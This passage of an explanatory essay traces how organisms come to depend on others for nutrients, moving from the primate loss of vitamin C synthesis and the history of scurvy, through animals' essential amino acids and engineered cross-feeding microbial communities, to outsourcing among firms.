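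### How the loss differs from the Black Queen case

Vitamin C synthesis in an animal is hardly leaky, because the animal keeps what it makes unless something eats it. Plants make the vitamin for their own use, and animals get it by eating plants or other animals. A mutant primate therefore did not depend on relatives that still had GULO, and its food did not become poorer in vitamin C as those relatives disappeared. A falling supply would not have stopped the loss partway, whereas *E. coli* auxotrophs lose their advantage as they become more common. The closest comparison is the alga with a steady supply of B12, in which dependent cells almost completely replaced independent ones.

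The other missing element is the saving from no longer making vitamin C. Grădinaru and Popa describe the metabolic burden of making it as relatively high, but they do not put a number on it, and even a rough estimate is uncertain. A human body holds about 1.5 grams of the vitamin and loses about 3 per cent a day, so it would need to make 45 milligrams a day to replace the loss. That would take about the same weight of glucose, which contains about 0.18 kilocalories, or 0.01 per cent of a 2,000-kilocalorie daily diet. If a 70-kilogram person needed as much per kilogram as the macaques with the highest requirement, the body would need to make 2,450 milligrams a day, which would take about 0.5 per cent of the diet.

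If a saving in energy brought an equal gain in fitness, Nₑ × s in an effective population of 10,000 would be about 0.9 with the lower figure and about 49 with the higher one. By the earlier rule of thumb, drift would determine whether the mutant spread in the first case, and selection would in the second. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build and run the enzymes, and an animal with plenty of food might gain nothing from the saving. So the loss could have spread by drift, by decay from disuse or because it saved energy, and the present evidence does not show which.

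Whatever caused the loss, it made other functions more important. Duque and colleagues conclude that the gene for absorbing vitamin C from the gut became essential in lineages without GULO. Mammals that can't make the vitamin also have more of a transport protein on their red blood cells. This protein takes in used vitamin C, which the cells then restore to its active form. These changes help an animal live on a limited supply of vitamin C, but it still needs some from food.

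### Scurvy at sea

Long sea voyages exposed this dependence on a large scale. Sailors lived for months on salted meat and dry biscuit, which contain almost no vitamin C. If the body takes in no vitamin C and loses 3 per cent of its remaining store each day, 1.5 grams falls to about 0.6 grams after one month, 0.24 after two and 0.1 after three. A sailor could therefore stay well for weeks and then fall ill far from any source of fresh food. As collagen weakened, gums bled, teeth loosened and old wounds reopened. Untreated scurvy was fatal. During George Anson's voyage round the world in 1740–44, well over half of the roughly 1,900 men who set out died, many of them from scurvy. Sailors feared it more than any other disease, according to Distillations' *The Age of Scurvy* (2017).

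In May 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy aboard HMS *Salisbury*. He chose 12 sailors with similar symptoms, kept them in the same part of the ship and gave them the same basic diet. Each pair of men also received a different daily treatment: cider, diluted sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced medicinal paste, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men who had eaten it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The men on cider improved slightly, and the others hardly at all.

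With only two men per treatment, an ordinary difference in recovery would have meant little, but this difference was very large. Mansueto and Good note that historians have considered Lind's experiment the first human clinical trial. Lind thought scurvy had several causes, including damp air, and did not conclude that it came from the lack of something in food. He also recommended preserving the juice by heating it until it thickened, which destroyed much of the vitamin.

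The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, nearly half a century after the trial, and scurvy soon became rare in the fleet. The navy had restored the sailors' supply of vitamin C without knowing which substance in the juice mattered, so it could not check whether a substitute would work.

### From lime juice to the vitamin

In the 1860s, the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. People often used the two names interchangeably, and limes are more acidic, so the change seemed harmless to those who thought the acid prevented scurvy. But lime juice contained much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed some of that. In tests during the First World War, lime juice was about a quarter as protective as lemon juice.

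The mistake went unnoticed for years because steamships had shortened most voyages, and sailors reached fresh food before their own stores ran out. Polar expeditions still spent long periods without fresh food. A British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 carried lime juice but still had a serious outbreak of scurvy. Some doctors concluded that citrus had never been a reliable remedy and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Fresh meat did prevent scurvy, which seemed to support them, but it worked because it contains a little vitamin C.

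Guinea pigs, which have lost the same gene, helped to end the confusion. In 1907, the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were trying to reproduce beriberi, another disease of poor diets, by feeding guinea pigs grain and bread. The animals developed scurvy instead, and foods that protected people, such as fresh cabbage and lemon juice, also protected them. Rats would not have developed scurvy, because they make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now measure how well a food prevented scurvy without waiting for an outbreak among people.

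Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C in 1928, before anyone knew what it was, and named it hexuronic acid. In 1932, Charles Glen King isolated the vitamin from lemons and identified it as the same substance, and tests on guinea pigs confirmed that hexuronic acid prevented scurvy. Norman Haworth established its structure in 1933. Nobody knew why people need vitamin C in their food until 1957, when Arthur Grollman and Albert Lehninger tested many animals for the enzymes that make it, as Mansueto and Good describe. They found the last enzyme in the pathway in rats, mice, dogs, cows, chickens and other animals, but not in guinea pigs, two species of monkey or any of the five humans they tested.

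## The amino acids that animals cannot make

Long before the ancestors of monkeys and humans lost vitamin C synthesis, the ancestors of all living animals lost the ability to make nine of the 20 amino acids in proteins: histidine, isoleucine, leucine, lysine, methionine, phenylalanine, threonine, tryptophan and valine. Nutritionists call these nine essential because animals have to eat them. Animals need the other 11 just as much but can make them from other compounds. *Five hundred million years of hunger* (Pickard, 2025) counts only five of the 11 as fully non-essential, because the body can't make enough of the other six during illness, stress or rapid growth.

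As with vitamin C, animals get these amino acids from food, not from neighbours that leak them. But animals need amino acids in much larger amounts, so there is a better case that losing the pathways saved them resources.

### When animals lost the pathways

Biologists date the loss by comparing animals with their closest living relatives, the choanoflagellates, which are mostly single-celled and eat bacteria. Richter, Fozouni and colleagues (2018), in *Gene family innovation, conservation and loss on the animal stem lineage*, catalogued the genes of 21 choanoflagellate species. In the pathways for making each of the nine amino acids, they found genes that no animal in the study had kept. The simplest explanation is that animals lost these genes after their lineage split from the choanoflagellates but before the living animal groups split from one another.

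An earlier survey, *Amino acids biosynthesis and nitrogen assimilation pathways* (Guedes, Prosdocimi and colleagues, 2011), suggested that the loss began before animals split from choanoflagellates, but it had only draft genomes for choanoflagellates. Pickard puts the loss at 500 to 550 million years ago, close to the burst of animal evolution known as the Cambrian explosion. That is probably too late, because sponges also lack all nine pathways and Richter and colleagues place the first animals more than 600 million years ago.

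According to Guedes and colleagues, several other groups, including the one that contains malaria parasites, independently lost the ability to make a similar set of amino acids. Groups rarely regain a lost pathway, but corals, jellyfish and their relatives regained the one that leads to phenylalanine and tryptophan by acquiring genes from bacteria.

Animals have also lost the ability to make some vitamins. *Complex Patterns of Gene Fission in the Eukaryotic Folate Biosynthesis Pathway* reports that all the animals sampled lack one branch of the pathway that makes folate (vitamin B9), as do several single-celled groups. Animals seem to have kept only the last two or three steps, which let them reuse folate from digested food. They can't make thiamine (vitamin B1) either, and different animal lineages lost the ability to make vitamin B6 at least three times. By contrast, animals probably never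 could make vitamin B12.

### Relaxed selection or saved energy

Guedes and colleagues favour relaxed selection as the explanation. Once the ancestors of animals lived by eating other organisms, their food contained all 20 amino acids, so a mutation that broke one of the pathways did little harm (C was close to zero). The first break made the rest of the pathway useless, so its other genes could decay as well. The benefit of losing the genes, B, could have been zero too.

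A research team in Zagreb argues that B was substantial. *Why animals (and predatory bacteria) outsource costly amino acids*, the team's paper on its 2026 study of animals, ranks the 20 amino acids by the energy needed to make them. Nearly all of those that need a lot of energy are essential, and nearly all of those that need little are non-essential. The team also compared the nine that animals can no longer make with other possible sets of nine, of which there are 167,960 in all, and found that the animals' set takes an unusually large amount of energy to make.

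This comparison is good evidence that the lost pathways are not a random set, but relaxed selection wouldn't produce a random set either. Amino acids that take more energy to make tend to have longer pathways. If a mutation is equally likely to disable any gene, a pathway of ten genes breaks ten times as often as a pathway of one, even when the loss saves no energy. Cells also use many of the amino acids that take little energy to make as starting materials for other compounds, such as the building blocks of DNA, so losing those pathways would do more harm. The Zagreb team includes this second point in its model. To separate the two explanations, a test would also have to account for pathway length.

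Pickard objects that if the energy needed to make an amino acid and its tendency to repel water explained the whole pattern, tyrosine, cysteine and alanine should be essential too. This is a weak objection to the energy argument, because animals make tyrosine from phenylalanine in a single step and take the sulphur for cysteine from methionine, so they already get the parts that take the most energy to make from food. They make alanine in one step from a common product of sugar breakdown.

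The energy argument is weaker for vitamins. Guedes and colleagues cite an older estimate that people need about 22 milligrams of essential amino acids per kilogram of body weight a day, and newer work that puts the figure more than five times higher. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is between 1.5 and about 8 grams a day, compared with only about a milligram of thiamine. *The importance of thiamine (vitamin B1) in humans* suggests that animals lost thiamine synthesis both because food supplied enough and because making it took energy. Because people need so little thiamine, the energy saved could have mattered only if building and running the enzymes took a significant amount.

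### Whether the loss made costly proteins affordable

The Zagreb team also argues that once organisms stop making amino acids that take a lot of energy to produce, they can use more of them. Kasalo, Domazet-Lošo and Domazet-Lošo (2025) tested this on 980 bacterial genomes in *Bacterial Amino Acid Auxotrophies Enable Energetically Costlier Proteomes*. A proteome is the full set of proteins that a genome encodes.

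They measured each amino acid's opportunity cost, which is the energy a cell uses to make it plus the energy it could have obtained by breaking down the starting materials instead. If synthesis uses 5 units of energy and the starting materials would have yielded 25, the opportunity cost is 30. The average for a proteome is

OC(proteome) = Σ OCᵢ × Fᵢ

where OCᵢ is the opportunity cost of amino acid i and Fᵢ is its share of all the amino acids in the proteome. The researchers estimated the saving from missing pathways as

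OC(savings) = Σ OCᵢ × AIᵢ

where AIᵢ is the proportion of the enzymes for making amino acid i that the species lacks.

Bacteria estimated to save more energy had more energy-intensive proteomes, whether the researchers assumed that the cells respired or fermented. Bacteria had also more often lost the ability to make amino acids that require more energy, but this correlation was only moderate when the cells were assumed to respire and not significant when they were assumed to ferment. In their larger survey, Ramoneda and colleagues had found no significant correlation between these losses and the energy needed to make the amino acids. Kasalo and colleagues suggest that different genomes, methods or energy estimates could explain the disagreement.

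The savings formula leaves out how much of each amino acid a cell uses. Tryptophan takes the most energy to make and counts most in the sum, but it is one of the rarest amino acids in proteins. If it took twice as much energy to make as leucine and were a tenth as common, the cell would use five times as much energy making leucine as making tryptophan. An organism that builds a dietary amino acid into protein also gives up the energy it could have had by burning that amino acid, so the real saving is smaller than the opportunity cost.

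The correlation shows how consistently energy savings rise with the average energy needed to make a proteome's amino acids, not how much that average differs between proteomes. The difference is probably small, since every proteome needs all 20 amino acids. Suppose the energy-intensive amino acids take an average of 40 units of energy to make and the others take 15. Raising the share of energy-intensive ones from 40 to 42 per cent would increase the proteome's average from 25 to 25.5 units, or by 2 per cent.

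*Convergence in Amino Acid Outsourcing Between Animals and Predatory Bacteria*, also from 2025, compares two related groups of bacteria that eat other bacteria. The Bdellovibrionota include species that can live only by predation, while most Myxococcota can also feed on dead matter or survive starvation as spores.

| | Bdellovibrionota | Myxococcota |
|---|---|---|
| Species examined | 89 | 203 |
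| Average number of amino acids they cannot make | 7.89 | 2.79 |
| Species whose missing amino acids were significantly costlier than the rest | 92% | 9% |
| Species whose missing set was unusually costly among possible sets | 61% | 7% |

The Bdellovibrionota have lost the ability to make nearly the same set of amino acids as animals, except that they still make lysine. They probably kept this pathway because bacteria use the compound just before lysine to build their cell walls. The amino acids in Bdellovibrionota proteomes also take significantly more energy to make than those in Myxococcota proteomes, and animals differ from choanoflagellates in the same way.

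This is fairly strong evidence that a reliable supply of food encourages the losses. It is weaker evidence about the role of energy, partly because of how the researchers identified the losses. They counted a pathway as lost if even one enzyme seemed to be missing. If they overlooked 2 per cent of enzymes, they would wrongly count 2 per cent of intact one-step pathways as lost, but 18 per cent of intact ten-step ones, which would make the missing amino acids seem to take more energy to make. But such errors can't easily explain why the two groups differ so much.

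The higher energy needed to make these proteomes could also have other causes. In a comment on the team's article, David Liberles asked whether animals and predatory bacteria might both have small effective populations. Genetic drift could then have removed pathways and let amino acids that take more energy to make build up in proteins, without either change causing the other.

A mutation bias towards certain DNA bases could also produce much of the difference in proteomes. Pickard points out that the codons for essential amino acids consist mostly of the bases A and U (U is the RNA counterpart of T). In the 980-genome study, the bacteria with the most missing pathways and the most energy-intensive proteomes were the Mollicutes and the Borreliaceae, whose genomes are very rich in A and T. Myxococcota genomes are very rich in G and C. The two extreme groups also account for 81 of the 980 species,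 but these aren't independent cases, because close relatives inherit both traits together. The Lactobacillales, which include many bacteria used to make yoghurt and cheese, vary widely in how many amino acids they can make, yet their proteomes are about equally energy-intensive. The team attributes this to fermentation, which lowers the energy needed to make amino acids.

So the correlations are consistent with the argument but can't establish that losing a pathway allowed proteins to contain more of the amino acids that take a lot of energy to make. A better test would follow many independent losses, allow for base composition, and check whether each lineage's proteins came to contain more of the particular amino acid it had stopped making. The team also suggests that freer use of energy-intensive amino acids may have helped new kinds of protein to evolve, but it hasn't tested this.

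Animals may use essential amino acids sparingly. Pickard notes that collagen and many proteins in skin, hair and nails contain few of them, and suggests that selection has kept these amino acids scarce in tissues that the body sheds.

### Restoring valine synthesis

Animals would need more than 40 genes to make all nine essential amino acids again, according to *Resurrecting essential amino acid biosynthesis in mammalian cells* (Trolle, McBee and colleagues, 2022). Some genes from the old pathways survive, but they have changed. Guedes and colleagues found that the animal version of one, which encodes an enzyme in the valine pathway, differs from the plant version by about 1.0 substitutions per site, compared with 0.4 between plants and fungi, which still use the enzyme to make valine. The surviving gene may descend from a duplicate that had a different function before animals lost the original.

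Most animals have also lost an enzyme that plants and fungi use to build ammonium into amino acids. Guedes and colleagues conclude that these animals depend on amino acids from food for nitrogen. Restoring the nine pathways would not by itself end that dependence.

Trolle and colleagues tested whether mammalian cells could still use a lost pathway. They put six *E. coli* genes into a line of hamster ovary cells to try to restore production of methionine, threonine, isoleucine and valine, the four amino acids whose pathways were missing the fewest genes. Four of the added genes should have been enough for both valine and isoleucine, because the cells already had enzymes for the last step. The other two were meant to fill gaps in possible routes to methionine and threonine.

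Only valine synthesis worked. In medium without valine, the number of modified cells rose by 32 per cent in six days, while the number of control cells fell by 88 per cent. But the modified cells grew more slowly when the researchers kept replacing the medium, apparently because this removed valine they had made and released. When half the medium came from earlier cultures of the same cells, they survived for 49 days. They doubled every 5.3 days on average in the first 24 days and every 21 days after that.

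The team confirmed the synthesis by feeding the cells sugar and another compound that contained a heavy form of carbon. Heavy carbon turned up in 32 per cent of the valine but in 86 per cent of the alanine, which the cells also had to make. The valine pathway was evidently too slow. One of its intermediates was also building up, which pointed to a shortage of the enzyme for the next step.

The researchers then added about seven extra copies of the gene for that enzyme. They also reduced the isoleucine in the medium, because isoleucine inhibits the first enzyme in the pathway. The improved cells doubled every 3.2 days for 39 days without valine or used medium, and seemed able to continue indefinitely. Cells of this kind normally double in about a day.

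The result shows that hundreds of millions of years without the pathway have not made mammalian cells incompatible with it. With plenty of valine available, the added genes didn't slow growth and changed the activity of only 51 genes. But valine synthesis, a relatively easy case, still required four new genes, extra copies of one of them and an adjusted medium, and cells that had to make their own valine grew slowly. The same four genes failed to restore isoleucine synthesis, perhaps because isoleucine shuts down its own production. A whole animal would also have to control the pathway in many different tissues.

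### Why the dependence has lasted

Animals have survived without these pathways through five mass extinctions, and Pickard notes that average surface temperatures ranged from 11 to 36°C over that period. They survived most likely because so many organisms supply the same compounds. Plants, most fungi and most bacteria make all 20 amino acids, and animals that eat other animals get them indirectly. Lysine from a bean is identical to lysine from a bacterium, so if one food species dies out, another can replace it.

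The suppliers also can't stop making amino acids, because they need them for their own proteins. A plant can protect itself with thorns or poisons, but it would die without lysine. By contrast, a bacterium that releases a siderophore might stop making it and use a neighbour's.

Suppose an animal has ten possible foods, each with a one-in-ten chance of disappearing in a given period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. A disaster that destroys most plant life would affect all ten at once, so having many foods would help much less. Having many foods also protects animals as a group better than it protects any one animal, which can still starve or live on food with too little of one amino acid. Knowable Magazine's *How plant-eaters snag their essential amino acids* describes various strategies that herbivores have evolved to get a balanced supply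 of amino acids.

The survival of animals is only one case, and organisms that died out when their supply failed cannot be counted. Even so, the comparison with more specialised partnerships suggests that the number of suppliers matters. Plants make most of the B vitamins that people need, according to *B Vitamins and the Brain*, and gut bacteria make some too. *Systematic genome assessment of B-vitamin biosynthesis suggests co-operation among gut microbes* found three different routes to biotin (vitamin B8) among 256 species and strains from the human gut.

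Tsetse flies, which live entirely on blood, rely on *Wigglesworthia*, a bacterium that lives inside them, for several B vitamins. *Unravelling the relationship between the tsetse fly and its obligate symbiont Wigglesworthia* reports that when researchers removed the bacterium with an antibiotic, compounds associated with vitamins B1, B2 and B6 fell to 13, 25 and 20 per cent of their normal levels. The flies had no other bacterium to replace it, and blood did not make up the difference.

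## What happens to cross-feeding communities when a partner is lost

The tsetse fly has only one supplier for several of its vitamins, so it suffers when that supplier disappears. In some cross-feeding communities the dependence is mutual, and losing either partner stops the other from growing. Suppose one strain of yeast makes lysine but not adenine, and another makes adenine but not lysine. If the first strain dies out, the second runs out of lysine and stops growing. The pair can also fail while both strains are alive, if there are too few cells to release enough of each compound.

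### Why a sparse pair fails

Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007), in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*, built such a pair from baker's yeast. They first disabled adenine production in one strain and lysine production in the other. When they washed the strains free of supplements and mixed them, both grew briefly on stored compounds and then died out. They then mutated each strain to overproduce the compound its partner lacked. With both overproduction mutations, mixtures could grow from about 100,000 cells per millilitre to about 50 million without added adenine or lysine.

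The team also grew each strain alone without its supplement, which shows how long it lasts without a partner. The lysine-dependent cells began to die after about 10 hours, but the adenine-dependent cells lasted about 70. This difference hurt the mixture because cells released the overproduced compounds mostly as they died. By the time the adenine-dependent cells released much lysine, most of the cells that needed it were already dead.

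A mixture can persist only if dying cells release enough to replace themselves by way of their partners. Let u be the number of new adenine-dependent cells that can grow on the adenine from one lysine-dependent cell. Let v be the number of new lysine-dependent cells that can grow on the lysine from one adenine-dependent cell. The condition is

u × v > 1

If u were 2 and v were 0.4, for example, 100 lysine-dependent cells would lead to 200 partners and then to only 80 new lysine-dependent cells, so the pair would shrink. Shou and colleagues estimated from their measurements that the product of u and v was about 22, far more than the pair needs to grow.

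Sparse mixtures still failed, because cells must also take up the compounds fast enough. Half as many cells in the same volume produce half the concentration of lysine. At such low concentrations, the lysine-dependent cells then grow half as fast, but they die at the same rate as before. Below a certain density, deaths outnumber divisions. The team calculated that the adenine-dependent strain has to reach a density of at least

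R = D × K / (V × v)

where D is the death rate of the lysine-dependent cells, V is the fastest rate at which one of them can take up lysine, and K is the concentration at which uptake is half as fast as that. (Here V and K are in amounts of lysine relative to what one new cell needs.) For these strains, R came to about 60,000 cells per millilitre.

The experiments fitted the calculation well. Of three mixtures that started close to the limit, with 11,000 cells of each strain per millilitre, two grew and one died out. Mixtures that started well above the limits always grew, even when one strain outnumbered the other 10,000 to 1, and the ratio later settled between 1:5 and 5:1. A severe imbalance therefore corrected itself as long as the culture was dense enough and contained a few cells of the rarer strain.

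Over time the pair also became better at surviving losses. Five newly grown mixtures typically survived a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold dilution. After ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, or about 70 generations, they typically survived one of 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold. The density they needed to survive fell from thousands of cells per millilitre to roughly 10 to 100. The team didn't identify the cause. The cells may have become better at surviving starvation, or they may have released more of the compounds or done so sooner.

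### The least tolerant partner

Dilution removes both partners equally, but many disturbances harm one much more than the other. In *Cross-feeding modulates antibiotic tolerance in bacterial communities*, Adamowicz, Flynn and colleagues (2018) tested whether the species least tolerant of an antibiotic limits all the species that depend on it.

The experiment used three species. *E. coli* lived on lactose and released acetate, which gave the other two their carbon. *Salmonella* released methionine, which this *E. coli* strain could not make. *Methylobacterium extorquens* broke down methylamine and released nitrogen in a form that all three could use. The table gives the median concentration at which each antibiotic stopped growth, in micrograms per millilitre.

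| | *E. coli* alone | *Salmonella* alone | *M. extorquens* alone | All three, cross-feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Tetracycline | 2 | 50 | 5 | 4 |

Ampicillin stopped *M. extorquens* from growing at 1 microgram when it needed nutrients from the other two species, but only at 100 micrograms when it grew alone. When the researchers supplied every nutrient, so that the three species competed instead of feeding each other, the most resistant species tolerated about as much antibiotic as it did alone. This is strong evidence that dependence on the other species, not simply their presence, lowered its tolerance.

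The community tolerated slightly more tetracycline than its least tolerant member did alone. Tetracycline breaks down quickly, and *E. coli* could not grow until its partners supplied nutrients, so it was probably exposed to less of the drug. *E. coli* grown alone also tolerated more tetracycline when the researchers withheld nitrogen and methionine for the first 20 hours.

A tolerant species can also protect its partners. *M. extorquens* makes an enzyme that destroys ampicillin, and on agar plates both of its partners grew closer to a disc of the drug when *M. extorquens* was present. But *M. extorquens* itself did worse in the cross-feeding community, where the drug cleared a circle about 37 millimetres across, than it did alone, where the circle was about 27 millimetres across.

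The effect was smaller where the dependence was only partial. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, grows poorly on mucus unless other bacteria break the mucus down first. Ampicillin at up to 25 micrograms per millilitre did not reduce its numbers when it grew alone. When it relied on the other bacteria, 5 micrograms per millilitre reduced its numbers because the drug harmed those bacteria. The reduction was only about twofold, since *P. aeruginosa* can still grow a little without them.

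### Larger communities of auxotrophs

*Controlling microbial community dynamics through engineered metabolic dependencies* (Mee, 2015) describes larger communities built from the 14 *E. coli* auxotrophs that Mee and colleagues had paired in 2014. In one set of experiments, each strain could not make two amino acids and had to get them from two partners. The team tested all 364 possible groups of three. When they left one strain out, the other two did not grow.

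The weakest exchange often limited the whole group. Pairs of strains, each needing a different amino acid, grew 43-fold for arginine and methionine and 98-fold for methionine and threonine, but hardly grew for arginine and threonine. A group of three strains needing these amino acids grew only threefold. There were exceptions, such as a group needing proline, tyrosine and threonine, which grew 58-fold although its best pair grew only 8-fold. In Mee's model, whichever partner supplies less sets each strain's growth. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the results, so the weakest exchange helps predict growth but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

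A community in which each strain lacked only one amino acid was much harder to break. The team mixed all 14 single auxotrophs and diluted the mixture 100-fold every day. Within three days, four strains dominated it: those needing arginine, lysine, methionine and threonine. The team then repeated the experiment four times, leaving out one of these strains each time:

| Strain left out | Main strains after seven days |
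|---|---|
| Lysine | Methionine, threonine |
| Arginine | Methionine, threonine |
| Threonine | Methionine, lysine, isoleucine |
| Methionine | Lysine, isoleucine, arginine, with some leucine |

The community survived each time one strain was left out. Thirteen of the 14 strains made each amino acid, so the remaining strains could still produce all of them. The isoleucine strain did well when the threonine strain was absent, apparently because the two compete for the same partners.

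This is good evidence that having several suppliers protects a community, but the test was mild because the strain was left out from the start, when all its possible replacements were still common. In an established community, most of those replacements would already be rare. Rare strains can still recover, though, as the isoleucine strain did in the full mixture when it later rose from low numbers and replaced the arginine strain.

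### How a gradual change can cause a sudden collapse

The yeast pair's minimum density is the key to one kind of sudden collapse. In a simplified model of two equally matched partners, let n be the density of each as a share of the most that the food supply allows. Each cell grows faster when its partner is common and slower as food runs out, and cells die at a constant rate d. The density changes at the rate

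dn/dt = n × [b × n × (1 − n) − d]

where b measures how strongly the partners help each other. If d is 16 per cent of b, the pair settles at 80 per cent of the maximum and dies out only if something pushes it below 20 per cent. If d rises to 24 per cent of b, the pair settles at 60 per cent, but it now dies out below 40 per cent. The product n × (1 − n) can never exceed a quarter, so once d is more than 25 per cent of b, deaths outnumber divisions at every density. The pair then falls from about half the maximum to nothing. The condition for collapse is therefore

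d > b / 4

If the density has already fallen below the lower limit, returning d to its old value will not save the pair unless someone also adds more cells.

In a community of many species, one extinction can also set off others. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) calls this a tipping cascade, in which the collapse of one part of a system triggers the collapse of others. In a food web, a cascade often starts with species at the bottom, but the loss of a top predator can also start one. In a cross-feeding community, it starts with the loss of a species that makes a compound others need.

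A calculation with invented numbers shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose a large community in which every species needs m compounds from others and each compound has s suppliers, chosen at random. A disturbance kills a share p of the species. The others survive as long as at least one supplier of each compound is left. Once the chain reaction is over, the surviving share x satisfies

x = (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − x)ˢ]ᵐ

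The term (1 − x)ˢ is the chance that all the suppliers of a given compound are gone. With five compounds and three suppliers of each, a disturbance that kills 19 per cent of species leaves about 75 per cent alive at the end. One that kills 20 per cent eventually leaves none. The tipping point depends heavily on the number of suppliers:

| Suppliers of each compound | Initial loss that destroys the whole community |
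|---|---|
| 1 | Any |
| 2 | Just over 5% |
| 3 | Just under 20% |
| 4 | About 32% |

Real communities could be more fragile than this, because a single antibiotic or heatwave may kill several suppliers of the same compound. The calculation also assumes that one surviving supplier can feed everyone, but selection may already have reduced the suppliers to just enough to meet the need. On the other hand, surviving suppliers may multiply, and dead cells or outside food may provide some of the missing compounds.

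In the models in *Nutrient limitation drives Turing instabilities in cross-feeding microbial communities* (2026), a well-mixed community can persist only if the energy entering it from outside exceeds a critical value. A simplified version, with only one typical strain and one exchanged compound, consistently underestimated this value compared with simulations of randomly assembled communities, so simple models may make a community look safer than it is.

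A tipping point in a model is only weak evidence of one in nature. *Assumptions on decision making and environment can yield multiple steady states* reports that a model community can have several stable outcomes because of what the modeller assumes about cells' metabolism and surroundings. The sudden collapses in the two calculations above also come from the assumptions that cells cannot grow without a partner and that every compound is essential.

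*Life Finds a Way* (Maley, Gershenson and Kauffman, 2025) makes different assumptions and finds no collapse. In its model, new species keep arriving and help or harm those already present. When more than about 60 per cent of interactions are harmful, the community stops growing, but a smaller core keeps rebuilding itself. But no species in the model needs a particular compound, and the model keeps counting help from species that have died out. It shows how newcomers can sustain a community, but it is little help in predicting what happens when the only supplier of an essential compound disappears.

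### When evolution breaks the exchange

A community can also lose a partner without any outside disturbance. Ye, Yang and Bai (2025), in *Asymmetric metabolic adaptations undermine stability in microbial syntrophy*, mixed an *E. coli* strain that needed lysine with one that needed arginine. The mixture settled within 96 hours at about two lysine-dependent cells for every arginine-dependent one, whichever strain started out 100 times as numerous as the other.

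The team then kept eight mixtures going for 25 days, diluting them 100-fold every five days. After about 35 generations, six had become sparse and two remained dense. The lysine-dependent strain made up as much as 98 per cent of the cells. It had come to release less arginine, so its partner grew poorly and the supply of lysine eventually fell as well. Because two mixtures stayed dense, the overall fall in density was not statistically significant. But the evolved mixtures grew significantly less than their ancestors had, which is better evidence that the exchange had deteriorated.

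*Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia* (2026) distinguishes ecological stability, a community's ability to keep its composition and function after a disturbance, from evolutionary stability, which depends on whether selection preserves the traits that hold the community together. Ye and colleagues' mixtures were ecologically stable, since they corrected large imbalances within days, but most of them were not evolutionarily stable.

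Other pairs have improved with time, as the yeast did. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment with two *E. coli* strains, one that needed leucine and one that needed lysine. After evolving together, the strains grew faster as a pair and reached higher densities. But they grew worse than their ancestors when researchers separated them and supplied the missing amino acid, so each strain would have lost more if the partnership had ended. It is not clear why some pairs strengthen and others break down.

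### Stored supplies and regained functions

Cells that lose a supplier can live for a while on what they have stored. In the yeast experiment, the lysine-dependent strain multiplied two- to fourfold after the team removed its lysine. Its partner survived for about three days without adenine. These stores can keep cells alive through a short interruption, but they only delay the collapse if the supplier doesn't return.

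Some auxotrophs also become independent again. Mee and colleagues kept six copies of the 14-strain mixture growing for 85 days, or about 650 generations. By day 50, more than half of the tested cells could grow without added amino acids, and by day 85 more than three-quarters could. These cells still carried the engineered mutations, so they must have gained another way to make the missing amino acid. The alga, in contrast, recovered when a piece of DNA left its broken gene. Genome sequencing of the bacteria revealed no single mutation that explained the change.

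The independent cells did not take over, which suggests that they still grew less well than ordinary *E. coli*. They would have had a great advantage if their partners had disappeared, but such mutants can rescue a population only if they appear in time. The yeast cells that needed lysine began to die within hours, whereas the *E. coli* strains had weeks to evolve while their partners kept them alive.

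### Auxotrophs and stability in nature

Auxotrophs are very common in some communities, which is surprising if dependence makes communities fragile. Johnson, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *Auxotrophic interactions*, review the evidence from seas and lakes and suggest that auxotrophy can make a community more stable. They expect this where species have many links to one another, several species make each compound, and competition stops any one species from growing without limit. Where only one species makes an essential compound, they expect the loss of that species to change the community drastically or destroy it.

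Field evidence that auxotrophy stabilises communities is weak. Surveys of aquatic microbes have found that auxotrophs and the species that could supply them often become common or rare together. Bacteria with small genomes, which are more likely to be auxotrophs, sometimes have unusually many statistical links to other species. Neither pattern shows that auxotrophy causes stability. Two species may increase together because both grow best at the same temperature or in the same season, and a statistical link doesn't show that one feeds the other.

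Stability could also cause auxotrophs to accumulate, because a mutant that depends on its neighbours is more likely to persist where they supply its nutrients steadily. This would make any link between auxotrophy and stability or diversity harder to interpret in the gut, where Ramoneda and colleagues found many auxotrophs. A host with a regular and varied diet could support more auxotrophs, more species and a more stable community, even if the auxotrophs did nothing to stabilise it.

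Measurements of recovery are also scarce. Johnson and colleagues cite an analysis of 247 studies in which 82 per cent of microbial communities changed after a disturbance, but relatively few studies checked whether the communities recovered. To test whether the number of auxotrophs affects recovery, researchers could build communities that differ only in how many members are auxotrophs, disturb them in the same way and follow them until they recover or collapse.

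## Outsourcing and supply-chain failure among firms

Firms also stop doing things that others will do for them. A carmaker may buy its brakes, and the brake maker may buy its castings. Outsourcing usually saves money, but a firm may lose the skill to do the work itself. When a supplier fails, the effects can reach firms that have never dealt with it.

### Choosing to make or buy

Economists call the choice between producing something and purchasing it the make-or-buy decision. *Make or Buy Decisions and Investments in New Process Technology* (2020) starts from a comparison between the cost of producing in-house and the market price. Buying also brings transaction costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and checking the work. A firm that looks only at cost will therefore buy when

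P + T < M

where P is the price, T is the transaction cost and M is what the firm saves by no longer making the part.

*Strategic Outsourcing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the standard case for buying from suppliers. It advises managers to concentrate on a few "core competencies" where the firm can excel, and to outsource activities that are not strategically critical and for which the firm has no special ability.

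Outsourcing one part can make outsourcing the next more attractive. Suppose a firm spends £80 million a year on each of two parts and £40 million on a workshop that serves both, for a total of £200 million. A supplier offers the first part for £70 million, including transaction costs. The firm accepts, and its total falls to £190 million. Another supplier then offers the second part for £115 million. The firm would have refused this offer at the start, when dropping the second part alone would have saved only £80 million. Now dropping it would save £120 million, because the workshop could close too, so the firm accepts and its total falls to £185 million.

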